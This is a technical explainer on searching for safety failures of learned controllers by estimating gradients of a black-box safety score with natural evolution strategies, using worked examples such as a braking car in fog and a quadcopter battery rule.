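# Finding failures of learned controllers by estimating the gradient of a black-box safety score with natural evolution strategies

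## Testing a learned controller through a safety score

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions and was trained instead of designed by an engineer. Nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and reading its weights tells an engineer little about when it will fail. Formal verification, which proves a system safe against every disturbance, works for some small networks, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks with millions of weights are generally too large for it. Engineers therefore have to test these controllers, mostly in simulation. Falsification is the search for one test in which a system violates its safety specification.

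Natural evolution strategies (NES) are one way to run that search. They score many randomly perturbed copies of a test and combine the perturbations, weighted by score, into an estimate of the direction in which the test becomes more dangerous. They use only the simulator's score, so they suit black boxes, which a tester can run and score but whose derivatives and internals are unavailable.

### The set-up

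The simulator runs the controller in a closed loop. At each time step, the controller receives an observation, such as a camera image or a distance reading, and returns an action. The simulator applies the action, simulates the car and its surroundings for a fraction of a second, and produces the next observation. An early mistake changes every observation that follows, so testers run whole episodes instead of checking single decisions.

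The test parameters x, a list of d numbers, specify the test before it starts. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses these numbers to represent the weather, the other agents in the scene and uncertain physical constants such as friction. Numbers can also represent movements that change over time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a car-transmission benchmark in which seven throttle settings and three brake settings, evenly spaced over 50 seconds with interpolation in between, specify the whole test, so d is 10.

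A rollout is one simulated run for a given x. A monitor uses the rollout to compute the safety score s(x), which is positive if the controller stayed safe and negative if it failed. Each evaluation of s is a query. The effort of a search is measured in queries because a single simulation takes hours for some industrial models, as Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, which presents the results of a yearly competition between falsification tools.

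Since x stays fixed during the rollout, the test cannot react to the controller. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023) counts this as a weakness of most test generation and argues that an environment that changes in response to the controller might expose worse problems. Adding control points to x makes a test richer, but the test still cannot react.

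### A braking car

Take a car whose learned controller has to stop for an obstacle 45 m ahead. The car brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, the time its perception network needs to recognise the obstacle. When fog exceeds 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the delay jumps to 0.9 s. The test parameters are the speed v, between 18 and 22 m/s, and the fog level f. The car covers v · delay before the brakes bite and v²/(2 · 8) = v²/16 while braking, and the score is the road left over, in metres:

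$$s = 45 - v \cdot \text{delay} - \frac{v^2}{16}$$

| Speed | Score, fog at or below 0.6 | Score, fog above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 15.75 m | 8.55 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 2 m |
| 22 m/s | 3.75 m | −5.05 m |

Within the allowed speeds, the car fails only in fog and only above roughly 20.6 m/s, where the score crosses zero. At 22 m/s in fog, it needs 50.05 m of road to stop and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The tester doesn't know this in advance and can only choose v and f and observe the score.

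### What the score measures

The crudest score is a binary failure flag, which is +1 if the rollout was safe and −1 if it was not. It is easy to define correctly, but it gives all safe tests the same score. For example, the braking car in clear air gets +1 at 22 m/s, when it is less than 4 m from failure, just as it does at 18 m/s.

A margin keeps that information. For collision avoidance, testers commonly use the miss distance, which Corso and colleagues define as the point of closest approach between two agents. But a distance cannot go below zero, so every crash scores the same. Testers can subtract a required clearance, so that passing at 0.5 m when 2 m is required scores −1.5, or they can measure how much more road the car would have needed, as the braking formula does.

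Many safety rules involve several quantities and some timing. The usual score for these is the robustness value of a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about signals over time. The simplest formula is an inequality, and its value is the amount by which it holds. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine these values. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over a time window, and "eventually" takes the maximum. For a long rule, these nested minima and maxima give a single number, which is negative if the rollout broke the rule.

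Ghosh and colleagues use a quadcopter that must not fly above 3 m when its battery is under 30%. In logical terms, either the battery b is above 0.3 or the altitude h is below 3, and this must always hold:

$$s = \min_t \, \max\big(b(t) - 0.3,\; 3 - h(t)\big)$$

With the battery at 25% and the altitude at 2.5 m, the inner maximum is max(−0.05, 0.5) = 0.5, which is safe. If the quadcopter climbs to 3.2 m, the maximum becomes max(−0.05, −0.2) = −0.05, a violation. At 10 m it is still −0.05, because the battery term now determines the maximum and altitude no longer affects it. This is a known problem with robustness scores, which mix units and in which one signal can mask another. Rescaling the signals helps, but as Corso and colleagues point out, it requires knowing their ranges in advance.

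### Three different tasks

A tester may want to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the overall probability of failure. Corso and colleagues give a formula for each goal, and the formulas below express them in terms of the safety score.

- **Falsification:** find any x with s(x) < 0.
- **Most-likely-failure analysis:** among all x with s(x) < 0, find the one that maximises p(x), where the density p describes how often each test would arise in operation.
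- **Failure probability estimation:** compute the probability that s(x) < 0 when x follows p.

The answers can differ widely. In the braking example, a search that minimizes s ends at 22 m/s in fog. If drivers seldom go that fast and thick fog is rarer than thin fog, the most likely failure is milder, at just over 20.6 m/s with fog just above 0.6. If instead every combination of speed and fog were equally common, the failure probability would be about 14%, since failures cover 35% of the speed range and 40% of the fog range.

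A developer who wants something to debug can use any failure. Acceptance and certification require the probability of failure, and estimating it needs additional methods, such as importance sampling. Finding any failure and finding the most likely one are both minimisation problems and share most of their tools. A tester can steer a falsifier towards likely failures by minimising s(x) − λp(x), where s is the safety score, p is the likelihood and λ is a weight chosen by hand. The Stanford AI Lab suggests that this may be easier to optimise than an exact objective that switches from safety to likelihood once the search has found a failure.

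### What a gradient would buy

The simplest falsifier draws x at random until a test fails. If one test in a thousand fails, this takes a thousand queries on average. The braking car example takes only about seven, so random testing is enough for it in practice. But failures quickly become rarer as they require more conditions. If a failure required ten independent conditions, each as common as fog above 0.6, about one random test in 9,500 would meet them all.

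Both situations occur in real benchmarks, sometimes on the same model. One rule for the car-transmission benchmark requires speed to stay under 120 for the first 20 seconds, so the robustness value is 120 minus the peak speed in that window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show that the failures are narrow. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives +0.42, while full throttle throughout gives −0.21. Khandait and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, uniform random sampling found no violation of this rule in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. For another rule, about engine speed, it found a violation in every run, after 19 simulations on average with piecewise-constant inputs.

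Guiding the search with the score helped on the hard rule, but not for every tool. With the same piecewise-constant inputs, CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool, found a failure in all ten runs, using an average of 31 simulations. ForeSee, which combines tree search over the formula with numerical hill climbing, succeeded in eight runs, and two other guided tools never did. GLLMPro, in which a language model proposes inputs from the written rule and the signal names, needed only one simulation every time, presumably because names like "throttle" and "speed" indicate which inputs to try. On the easier rule, random sampling needed fewer simulations than several of the guided tools. The tools differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the value of a gradient, but they suggest that following a score is useful when failures are rare and adds little when they are common.

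The gradient ∇s(x) tells us more about how to lower the score than a random draw, which uses a query and gives the score at only one point. The gradient lists the d partial derivatives of s, so it shows how s responds to every parameter, and a small enough step against it lowers the score. For the braking car at 20 m/s in clear air, the derivative with respect to speed is −0.5 − 20/8 = −3, so each extra metre per second reduces the margin by about 3 m.

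*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a differentiable simulator, reverse-mode differentiation can compute the whole gradient with about as much compute as a few simulations, however many parameters there are. It does this by working backwards from the final score through the recorded rollout. For a test with a thousand parameters, that is very little compute. The main burden is memory, because the backward pass needs the states from the forward pass. A gradient obtained by differentiating through the simulator and controller is called a first-order gradient.

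### Why the simulator rarely supplies one

The software is often closed. A supplier may provide a program without its source code, or a regulator may test a product whose maker wants to keep its workings private. The Stanford AI Lab describes an extreme case in which Lee and colleagues searched for failures of an aircraft collision avoidance system without access to the simulator's state. They could influence a run only through the seed of the simulator's random number generator.

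Even when a simulator is open source, parts of it typically have no useful derivative. For example, a rendered camera image changes abruptly when the edge of one object passes in front of another. Differentiable renderers use special techniques to handle these visibility boundaries, and a simulator without these techniques gives unreliable derivatives through the camera.

Physical contact causes a related problem. Until a robot touches an object, the object's motion does not depend on the robot's, so a score based on that motion has a zero derivative, as *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains. Softening the simulated contact makes the derivative nonzero, but the derivative then describes the softened physics, and a failure that exists only in the softened simulator is of little use for safety testing. As the contact model becomes stiff enough to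 be faithful, however, first-order gradients develop large variance across contact events, according to *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026).

Minima over time are a milder problem. The derivative of a minimum depends only on the worst instant of the rollout, and the score has a kink where the worst instant switches. A descent method can often get past a kink because there is still a usable slope on either side. Kapoor and colleagues describe smooth substitutes for the minimum and maximum, which help if the trajectory itself has derivatives.

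A score that depends on a variable only through a threshold has no slope in that variable. In the braking example, the derivative of s with respect to fog is zero at every fog level except 0.6, where it does not exist. A tester with exact derivatives who starts at 20 m/s in clear air would raise the speed to 22 m/s, reach a score of 3.75 m and stop, missing the failure because the fog derivative there is zero.

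Averaging the derivatives does not help. If the tester draws many fog levels around 0.55 at 20 m/s, the derivative is zero at every draw, so the average is also zero. The average *score*, however, falls from 10 m towards 2 m as the centre of the draws moves up, because more of them land beyond 0.6. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh et al., 2022) shows that, in general, an estimator that averages derivatives is biased where the underlying function jumps. A zeroth-order estimator, which uses only sampled scores, stays unbiased, but its variance is often high, and reducing it takes more queries.

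## From random perturbations to a gradient estimate

NES follows the gradient of the average score over nearby tests, which a tester can estimate from rollouts alone.

### The smoothed score

Let ε be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and let the smoothing scale σ set the size of the perturbations. The smoothed score is the average score of tests scattered around x:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

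The same σ applies to every parameter, so the parameters need comparable scales. For the braking car, let the rescaled speed be u = (v − 18)/4, which runs from 0 to 1 over the allowed speeds, as fog does. With σ = 0.1, a typical perturbation is then 0.4 m/s in speed and 0.1 in fog.

Suppose the tester holds the speed at 20 m/s and perturbs only the fog, around a central level f. A draw exceeds 0.6 with probability Φ((f − 0.6)/0.1), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Each such draw scores 2 m instead of 10 m, so J = 10 − 8Φ((f − 0.6)/0.1), which falls smoothly as f increases even though s drops abruptly at 0.6. At f = 0.55, about 31% of the draws exceed 0.6, J is about 7.5 m, and its slope is −28, a loss of 2.8 m per extra 0.1 of fog.

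*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) shows that Gaussian smoothing produces a differentiable function for every positive smoothing scale. The paper considers functions that have a slope in every direction, which a function with a jump may lack. The derivation below also allows jumps, as long as the score does not grow too quickly far from x.

A Gaussian has no bounds, so s has to be defined well outside the range of tests of interest, as Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Nesterov's work. At a fog level of 0.95 with σ = 0.1, about 31% of draws exceed 1, and the simulator may reject them. The tester can run the nearest allowed test instead. This extends the score beyond its range, and the formulas below hold for the extended score as long as the tester uses the original, unclipped ε in them.

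### The gradient without a derivative of s

Write z = x + σε for the test that the simulator actually runs. Its density is a Gaussian centred on x:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The gradient of the smoothed score then follows in five lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla J(x) &= \nabla_x \int s(z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz \\
&= \int s(z)\, \nabla_x\, p(z \mid x)\, dz \\
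&= \int s(z)\, p(z \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(z \mid x)\, dz \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[s(z)\, \frac{z - x}{\sigma^2}\right] \\
&= \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[s(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line writes the average as an integral over all tests z. There, x appears only in the density, so the second line differentiates only the density and not s. The third line uses the log-derivative identity, ∇p = p ∇log p, to turn the integral back into an expectation under p. The fourth line uses the gradient of log p with respect to x, which is (z − x)/σ² because log p is a constant minus ‖z − x‖²/(2σ²). The last line substitutes z − x = σε.

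No derivative of s appears because the score s(z) of a given test z does not depend on x. Moving x changes only how likely the tester is to draw that test, and the tester knows this probability exactly because they chose the Gaussian.

If s is differentiable, integrating by parts gives a second expression for the same gradient, E[∇s(x + σε)], the average of the derivatives at the perturbed points. This is Stein's lemma, which *StyleFool* (2022), a paper on fooling video classifiers, cites as the basis of its estimator. The two expressions differ when s jumps, as it does at the fog threshold, where only the expression that uses scores gives the correct −28.

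### Estimating it from rollouts

Replacing the expectation with an average over N random directions gives the simplest estimator:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\, \varepsilon_i$$

The estimate takes N queries and is unbiased, so over many repetitions it averages to ∇J(x), whatever N is. This also holds if the simulator is itself random, in which case s(x) is the mean score of test x.

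In this form, however, the estimator is very noisy. Suppose every test near x scores 10 m, so the true gradient is zero. With σ = 0.1, each query contributes 10ε/0.1 = 100ε. These contributions cancel on average, but after 100 queries each component of the estimate is still typically off by 10.

Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every score removes most of this noise:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(s(x + \sigma\varepsilon_i) - b\big)\, \varepsilon_i$$

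The baseline b does not change the expectation, because E[bε] = b E[ε] = 0. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2008), which introduced NES, gives an equivalent argument for any search distribution. A density always integrates to 1, so the gradient of that integral is zero, and adding any multiple of it changes nothing. With b = s(x), which requires one extra query, the estimator becomes a finite difference along random directions. In the flat region it returns exactly zero. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (Jordana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a constant to the score does not change this version but can make the version without a baseline arbitrarily large.

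Using the average of the N sampled scores as the baseline b requires no extra score evaluations. Because this average includes the score it is subtracted from, b depends on ε, which scales the expected gradient estimate by (N − 1)/N. Dividing the sum in the gradient estimate by N − 1 instead of N corrects this exactly.

Most implementations use antithetic pairs. For each direction, the tester runs two tests on opposite sides of x:

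$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2N\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(s(x + \sigma\varepsilon_i) - s(x - \sigma\varepsilon_i)\big)\, \varepsilon_i$$

This takes 2N queries. Since −ε has the same distribution as ε, E[s(x − σε)ε] equals −E[s(x + σε)ε]. The difference therefore has twice the expectation of a single term, and the 2 in the denominator corrects for this. Any baseline cancels in the subtraction, so there is no need to choose one. Curvature also cancels, because it changes the score equally on both sides of x.

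When the score is smooth and σ is small, each pair measures the slope g·ε along the direction ε, where g is the gradient, and contributes the vector (g·ε)ε. A single contribution can point well away from g, but the expected value is g because E[εεᵀ] is the identity matrix. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) describe the method as finite differences on a random Gaussian basis in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

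A paper's "number of samples" can mean either queries or mirrored pairs of queries, which matters when comparing query counts. In the main text of Ilyas and colleagues, n is the total number of queries, including the mirrored ones, but in their algorithm listing it is the number of pairs, so the same n means twice as many queries.

### One estimate by hand

This example uses the braking car at 20 m/s in fog of 0.55, which is x = (0.5, 0.55) in the rescaled units, with σ still at 0.1. A real search would draw the directions at random, but the three below were chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Their components have sizes that a standard normal often produces. The last column gives the score at x + σε minus the score at x − σε.

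| Direction ε (speed, fog) | Test at x + σε | Score | Test at x − σε | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 20.4 m/s, fog 0.65 | 0.63 m | 19.6 m/s, fog 0.45 | 11.19 m | −10.56 |
| (1, −1) | 20.4 m/s, fog 0.45 | 8.79 m | 19.6 m/s, fog 0.65 | 3.35 m | 5.44 |
| (−1.2, 0.3) | 19.52 m/s, fog 0.58 | 11.43 m | 20.48 m/s, fog 0.52 | 8.55 m | 2.88 |

Multiplying each direction by its difference and adding up gives

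$$-10.56\,(1, 1) + 5.44\,(1, -1) + 2.88\,(-1.2, 0.3) = (-8.58, -15.14)$$

and dividing by 2Nσ = 0.6 gives an estimate of (−14.3, −25.2). The exact gradient of the smoothed score here is (−12.5, −28.2). In the original units, the estimate is a loss of 3.6 m for each extra metre per second and 2.5 m for each extra 0.1 of fog, against exact values of 3.1 m and 2.8 m. Six queries will not usually get this close.

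The third pair shows where the error comes from. Both of its tests are in thin fog, which doesn't affect either score, so the whole 2.88 m difference is due to speed. But the formula multiplies this difference by both components of ε, so this pair alone gives a fog component of +4.3, which wrongly implies that fog makes the car safer. These errors have random signs and cancel as the number of directions grows.

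The search moves against the gradient. A step of length 0.1 in that direction leads to about 20.2 m/s and fog of 0.64, where the score is 1.3 m, down from 10 m.

### What the natural gradient changes

The word "natural" refers to how the method measures the length of a step. A gradient gives the direction of steepest change per unit of distance, so it depends on how distance is defined. The plain gradient uses the distance moved by the parameters of the search distribution, while the natural gradient uses the change in the distribution itself, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. For example, shifting the centre of a Gaussian by 0.1 makes almost no difference if σ is 10 but produces an almost entirely new set of tests if σ is 0.001.

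For a small change δ in the parameters, the divergence is about ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, F = E[∇log p (∇log p)ᵀ]. The natural gradient is F⁻¹∇J. When only the centre x can move, ∇log p is ε/σ, so

$$F = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^{\top}]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{I}{\sigma^2}, \qquad F^{-1}\nabla J(x) = \sigma^2\, \nabla J(x) = \sigma\, \mathbb{E}\big[s(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

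With σ fixed, the natural gradient is therefore the plain gradient times σ². It points in the same direction, and a tester who sets the step size by hand can include the factor σ² in that choice. For the braking car, multiplying by σ² turns (−14.3, −25.2) into (−0.143, −0.252).

The distinction starts to matter when the search also adapts σ. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in one dimension in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, a longer paper with the same title as the original. Under the plain gradient, a draw contributes its score times ε/σ to the update of the centre and its score times (ε² − 1)/σ to the update of σ. The search has to shrink σ to settle on a minimum, but both updates grow as σ shrinks, and eventually the search jumps away from the minimum it has just found. Wierstra and colleagues tried to minimise z² this way, with ten samples per step and a small learning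 rate, and the medians over 1,000 runs showed that the search failed to settle on the minimum.

For the pair (centre, σ), the Fisher matrix has 1/σ² and 2/σ² on its diagonal. Multiplying by its inverse changes the two factors to σε and σ(ε² − 1)/2, which shrink with σ, so the search can narrow without becoming unstable.

### Full NES, and the version that testers use

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s and 1970s, when Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel proposed optimising a design by mutating it at random and keeping the best variants. The 2008 paper replaced the selection step with a gradient computed from all the variants' scores. The 2014 paper credits the idea of a gradient on a search distribution to Berny's work in 2000 and 2001.

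Full NES adapts the whole covariance matrix of the Gaussian as well as its centre. If danger increases along a narrow diagonal valley, for example where a failure requires higher speed and later braking together, the Gaussian can stretch along the valley, so the search wastes fewer queries on either side. But the covariance matrix for d parameters has d(d + 1)/2 free entries to learn, which is 55 for the ten-parameter car-transmission benchmark and about half a million for a test with a thousand parameters. The 2008 algorithm fitted the natural gradient and the baseline together by linear regression, which needed at least 1 + d + d² samples in each round, or 111 for the transmission benchmark. Its experiments used at most 15 dimensions. For larger problems, Wierstra and colleagues propose separable NES, which adapts one scale per parameter and ignores correlations.

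Full NES also replaces scores with ranks. It sorts the λ tests of a round from best to worst and gives the k-th one the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \log(\lambda/2 + 1) - \log k\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{\lambda} \max\big(0,\ \log(\lambda/2 + 1) - \log j\big)} - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

In a search for failures, "best" means the lowest safety score. Of the six tests in the braking example, the one at 0.63 m gets a weight of 0.42, the one at 3.35 m gets 0.13, the one at 8.55 m gets −0.05, and the other three get −0.17 each. Multiplying the perturbations by these weights and adding them gives the direction (0.46, 0.89), almost the same as the downhill direction from the raw scores, (0.49, 0.87).

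The two would differ more if one score were extreme. A test that scored −500 m would dominate an average of raw scores, but its rank weight would still be 0.42. Ranks also keep the search the same under any rescaling of the score that preserves order, such as taking its logarithm or cube. This is convenient for a safety score whose units are partly arbitrary. Ranks cannot recover a signal that the score masks, as in the quadcopter example. If the score is a binary failure flag, all the ranks tie when every test in the round is safe.

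Ranks also have a theoretical drawback. Unlike a baseline or antithetic pairs, they change the expectation of the estimate, so a rank-based search no longer follows the gradient of J.

Like full NES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), the best-known evolution strategy, maintains a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix and weights its samples by rank. It differs in some ways, notably in using "evolution paths", which are running records of recent moves that smooth out random effects between rounds. Wierstra and colleagues cite a 2010 proof that CMA-ES follows an approximate natural gradient and conclude that it arguably belongs to the NES family.

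Papers on adversarial testing usually use "NES" to mean something much simpler. This usage comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who searched for small changes to an image that would make a classifier assign it a chosen wrong label. They took their version from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), who trained policies in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* with antithetic pairs and a Gaussian of fixed σ, after finding no benefit from adapting σ. Ilyas and colleagues dropped the rank transformation and moved the image by the sign of each gradient component, which discards the length of the estimate. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) and *StyleFool* also use a Gaussian with antithetic sampling and call it NES. CMA-ES is therefore closer to the original NES than the method these papers call NES.

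Ilyas and colleagues used the simple version to attack a standard ImageNet classifier. They succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 test images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They estimated that earlier attacks, which relied on substitute networks or perturbed each coordinate separately, needed millions of queries. A query to a classifier is a single pass through a network, but if each query were a one-minute rollout, 11,550 of them would take about eight days on one machine.

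### Relatives of the estimator

Several fields arrived at nearly the same formula, and the differences affect which of their results a tester can borrow.

Optimisation theorists know the method as Gaussian smoothing, from Nesterov's 2011 paper and its 2017 journal version with Vladimir Spokoiny. Nesterov shows that the one-query, forward-difference and symmetric forms have the same expectation, then works out how much slower descent is when it uses only function values. For convex functions, it usually needs at most d times as many iterations as a method with true gradients, where d is the number of parameters. The failure landscape of a learned controller is rarely convex, so this is only a guide to how the number of iterations grows with dimension. Nesterov wants a small smoothing scale so that the smoothed function stays close to the original, whereas a tester may want σ large enough for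 some of the perturbed tests to land beyond a threshold.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is older. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, describes an estimator that also runs two tests at x ± cΔ, where Δ is a random vector and c is a small number. It then *divides* the difference by each component of Δ instead of multiplying by it:

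$$\hat g_i = \frac{s(x + c\Delta) - s(x - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

If every component of Δ is +1 or −1, dividing by a component gives the same result as multiplying by it, so the first two pairs in the braking example are also valid SPSA pairs. This is not true of Gaussian components, and Spall's conditions exclude them because a normal variable is often close enough to zero that the average size of its reciprocal is infinite. Salimans and colleagues list SPSA as another name for the Gaussian estimator, but the two share only the general idea, not the formula. SPSA's convergence results also assume that c shrinks towards zero as the search proceeds and that the function is smooth near its minimum, so they do not carry over to a search with a fixed σ on a score with a cliff.

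Spall's main experiment shows how perturbing all parameters at once saves evaluations. He tuned the 412 weights of a neural network that controlled a simulated wastewater plant. Ordinary finite differences, which perturb one weight at a time, needed 824 evaluations per step, while SPSA needed two. After the first few steps, the methods reached similar accuracy at each step, but over 80 steps SPSA used 160 evaluations, compared with 65,920 for finite differences.

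Salimans and colleagues use the same estimator to train a policy, adding noise to its weights and climbing towards higher reward. A tester instead leaves the controller's weights fixed, adds noise to the test and descends towards failure. Testing can be parallelised in the same way as their training, with almost no data exchanged between machines, because each rollout returns a single number and machines that share random seeds can reconstruct one another's perturbations. Salimans and colleagues ran up to 1,440 parallel workers and trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes.

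They also compare the method with REINFORCE, Ronald Williams's 1992 reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, by moving the policy along reward × ∇log π(action), where π is the probability of the action. It uses the log-derivative identity from the derivation above but usually adds noise to the action at every time step. Its gradient then contains one random term per step, and its variance grows roughly in proportion to the length of the episode. Perturbing a fixed vector once per episode avoids this growth. The 50-second transmission test uses ten random numbers regardless of the simulator's time step. This advantage would disappear if every time step had its own entry in x, because d would then grow with the length of the rollout.

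Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, make the connection exact. Suppose an agent takes only one action, an entire test z, which it draws from a Gaussian policy centred on x, and receives the reward −s(z). Its expected reward is −J(x), so maximising it minimises the smoothed score. For this agent, ∇log π is ε/σ, and REINFORCE with s(x) as its baseline is, term by term, the forward-difference estimator. They present the link as previously unrecognised. The explicit theorem may be new, but the 2008 paper already combined the log-derivative identity with a baseline, and Salimans and colleagues noted the resemblance to REINFORCE.

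The useful part of Qiu and colleagues' method comes from reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, ZoAR, keeps a buffer of recent queries and uses their average score as the baseline, with the N − 1 correction. This average estimates the smoothed score around x, whereas a single query at x can be misleading near a cliff. For the braking car at fog 0.55, s(x) is 10 m while the smoothed score is about 7.5 m. ZoAR also reuses the buffered queries in the gradient estimate, which saves rollouts. But each stored perturbation was drawn around an earlier centre, so the estimate averages gradients along the recent path. If the search has just crossed a threshold, part of that average still comes from the other side.

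## How the smoothing scale decides what the search can see

A tester wants to lower the safety score s, but the estimator measures the slope of a smoothed score J. The smoothing scale σ determines how much J differs from s. A small σ keeps them close where s is smooth, but it can make the search miss a failure completely if s drops abruptly there.

### On a smooth score

Nesterov derived limits on the gap between s and J, and on the gap between their gradients:

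$$
\begin{aligned}
|J(x) - s(x)| &\le \sigma L_0 \sqrt{d} \\
|J(x) - s(x)| &\le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2 L_1 d \\
\lVert \nabla J(x) - \nabla s(x) \rVert &\le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma L_1 (d+3)^{3/2} \\
\lVert \nabla J(x) - \nabla s(x) \rVert &\le \tfrac{1}{6}\,\sigma^2 L_2 (d+4)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

Here d is the number of test parameters, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. L₀ is the most the score can change per unit of distance in x. L₁ and L₂ are the same limits for the score's gradient and matrix of second derivatives, respectively. Each bound holds only if its constant is finite.

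A perturbation of d parameters has a typical length of σ√d, which grows with the dimension. With σ = 0.1, the length is about 0.3 for the ten-parameter transmission benchmark and 3.2 for a test with a thousand parameters. To keep the first two bounds constant as d grows, a tester has to shrink σ in proportion to 1/√d.

These bounds are worst cases. For the braking car in clear air, the score in terms of the rescaled speed u is 15.75 − 11u − u², so L₁ is 2. The second bound allows a gap of σ², and J is lower than s by exactly that much, which is 1 cm at σ = 0.1. The third bound allows the slopes to differ by 0.8 at the same σ, but they are equal, because the slope of a quadratic is a straight line, and averaging a straight line over symmetric perturbations gives its value at the centre. The fourth bound correctly gives a difference of zero, since L₂ is zero for a quadratic.

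Nesterov also shows that the gradient of J changes by at most 2L₀√d/σ per unit of distance. A larger σ therefore makes J smoother, so the search can take longer steps before it needs a new gradient estimate.

If every score were smooth and every simulator exact, a tester could make σ as small as the computer's arithmetic allows. But where the score jumps, L₀, L₁ and L₂ are all infinite, so the bounds don't help the tester choose σ.

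### At a cliff

Suppose the score drops by h at a distance a from the current test, along one parameter, and is otherwise flat. A perturbed test lands beyond the drop with probability Φ(−a/σ), so J is lower than s by hΦ(−a/σ). Differentiating gives the slope of J towards the cliff:

$$-\frac{h}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \varphi(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-t^2/2}$$

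The factor φ(a/σ)/σ is the density of the draws at the edge of the cliff. If the centre moves a tiny distance δ towards the edge, a fraction δ · φ(a/σ)/σ of the draws crosses it, and the score of each drops by h.

At 20 m/s, thick fog reduces the braking car's margin by 8 m, so h = 8. The threshold at 0.6 is 0.2 away from a fog level of 0.4, so a = 0.2.

| σ | Draws beyond the threshold | Draws outside the fog range 0–1 | Slope of J in fog (m per unit) |
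|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003% | almost none | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | almost none | −4.3 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 2.4% | −9.7 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 33% | −5.9 |
| 1 | 42% | 62% | −3.1 |

The slope in speed is about −12 at all the smaller scales. At σ = 0.2, the search therefore raises speed and fog together and moves toward the failure. At σ = 0.05, only about one draw in 32,000 lands in thick fog, so the search raises only speed and misses the failure, as it would with exact derivatives.

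The slope is steepest at σ = a, where it equals 0.24h/a, so doubling the distance to the cliff halves the maximum slope. The distance a is usually unknown, but setting σ too high reduces the slope less than setting it too low. At σ = 4a, the slope is still 40% of its maximum, while at σ = a/4 it is 0.2%.

### Why averaged derivatives miss the cliff

The same formula explains why averaging derivatives gives a biased estimate of the slope at a jump. The slope of J is the average derivative of s plus a contribution from draws that cross the edge. A first-order estimator includes only the average derivative, which is zero for fog. An estimate from sampled scores includes both terms because some rollouts land beyond the edge.

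Taking more samples doesn't reveal the error. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh et al.) points out that the sampled derivatives of a step function are all identical, so their measured variance is zero. An engineer who uses low variance as a sign of quality would choose the wrong estimator.

Many simulators replace jumps with steep ramps, which makes the first-order estimator unbiased in theory. Suppose the car's reaction delay rose gradually over a fog range of 0.001 around the threshold. The derivative would be −8,000 inside this ramp and zero elsewhere. With σ = 0.2, about one draw in 830 would land on the ramp. A batch of 100 draws would miss it 89% of the time and give a slope of exactly zero. Most of the remaining batches would give −80. The average over many batches would be the correct −9.7, but hardly any batch would come close. Suh and colleagues call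 this "empirical bias". They find it in simulated friction, where a narrower ramp is more realistic but makes the problem worse.

The score-based estimator has the opposite weakness. Suh and colleagues show that if the scores lie between −B and B, the total variance of the estimator's simplest form is at most B²d/(Nσ²). This bound does not depend on how steep the score is, but it grows with the dimension d and as σ shrinks.

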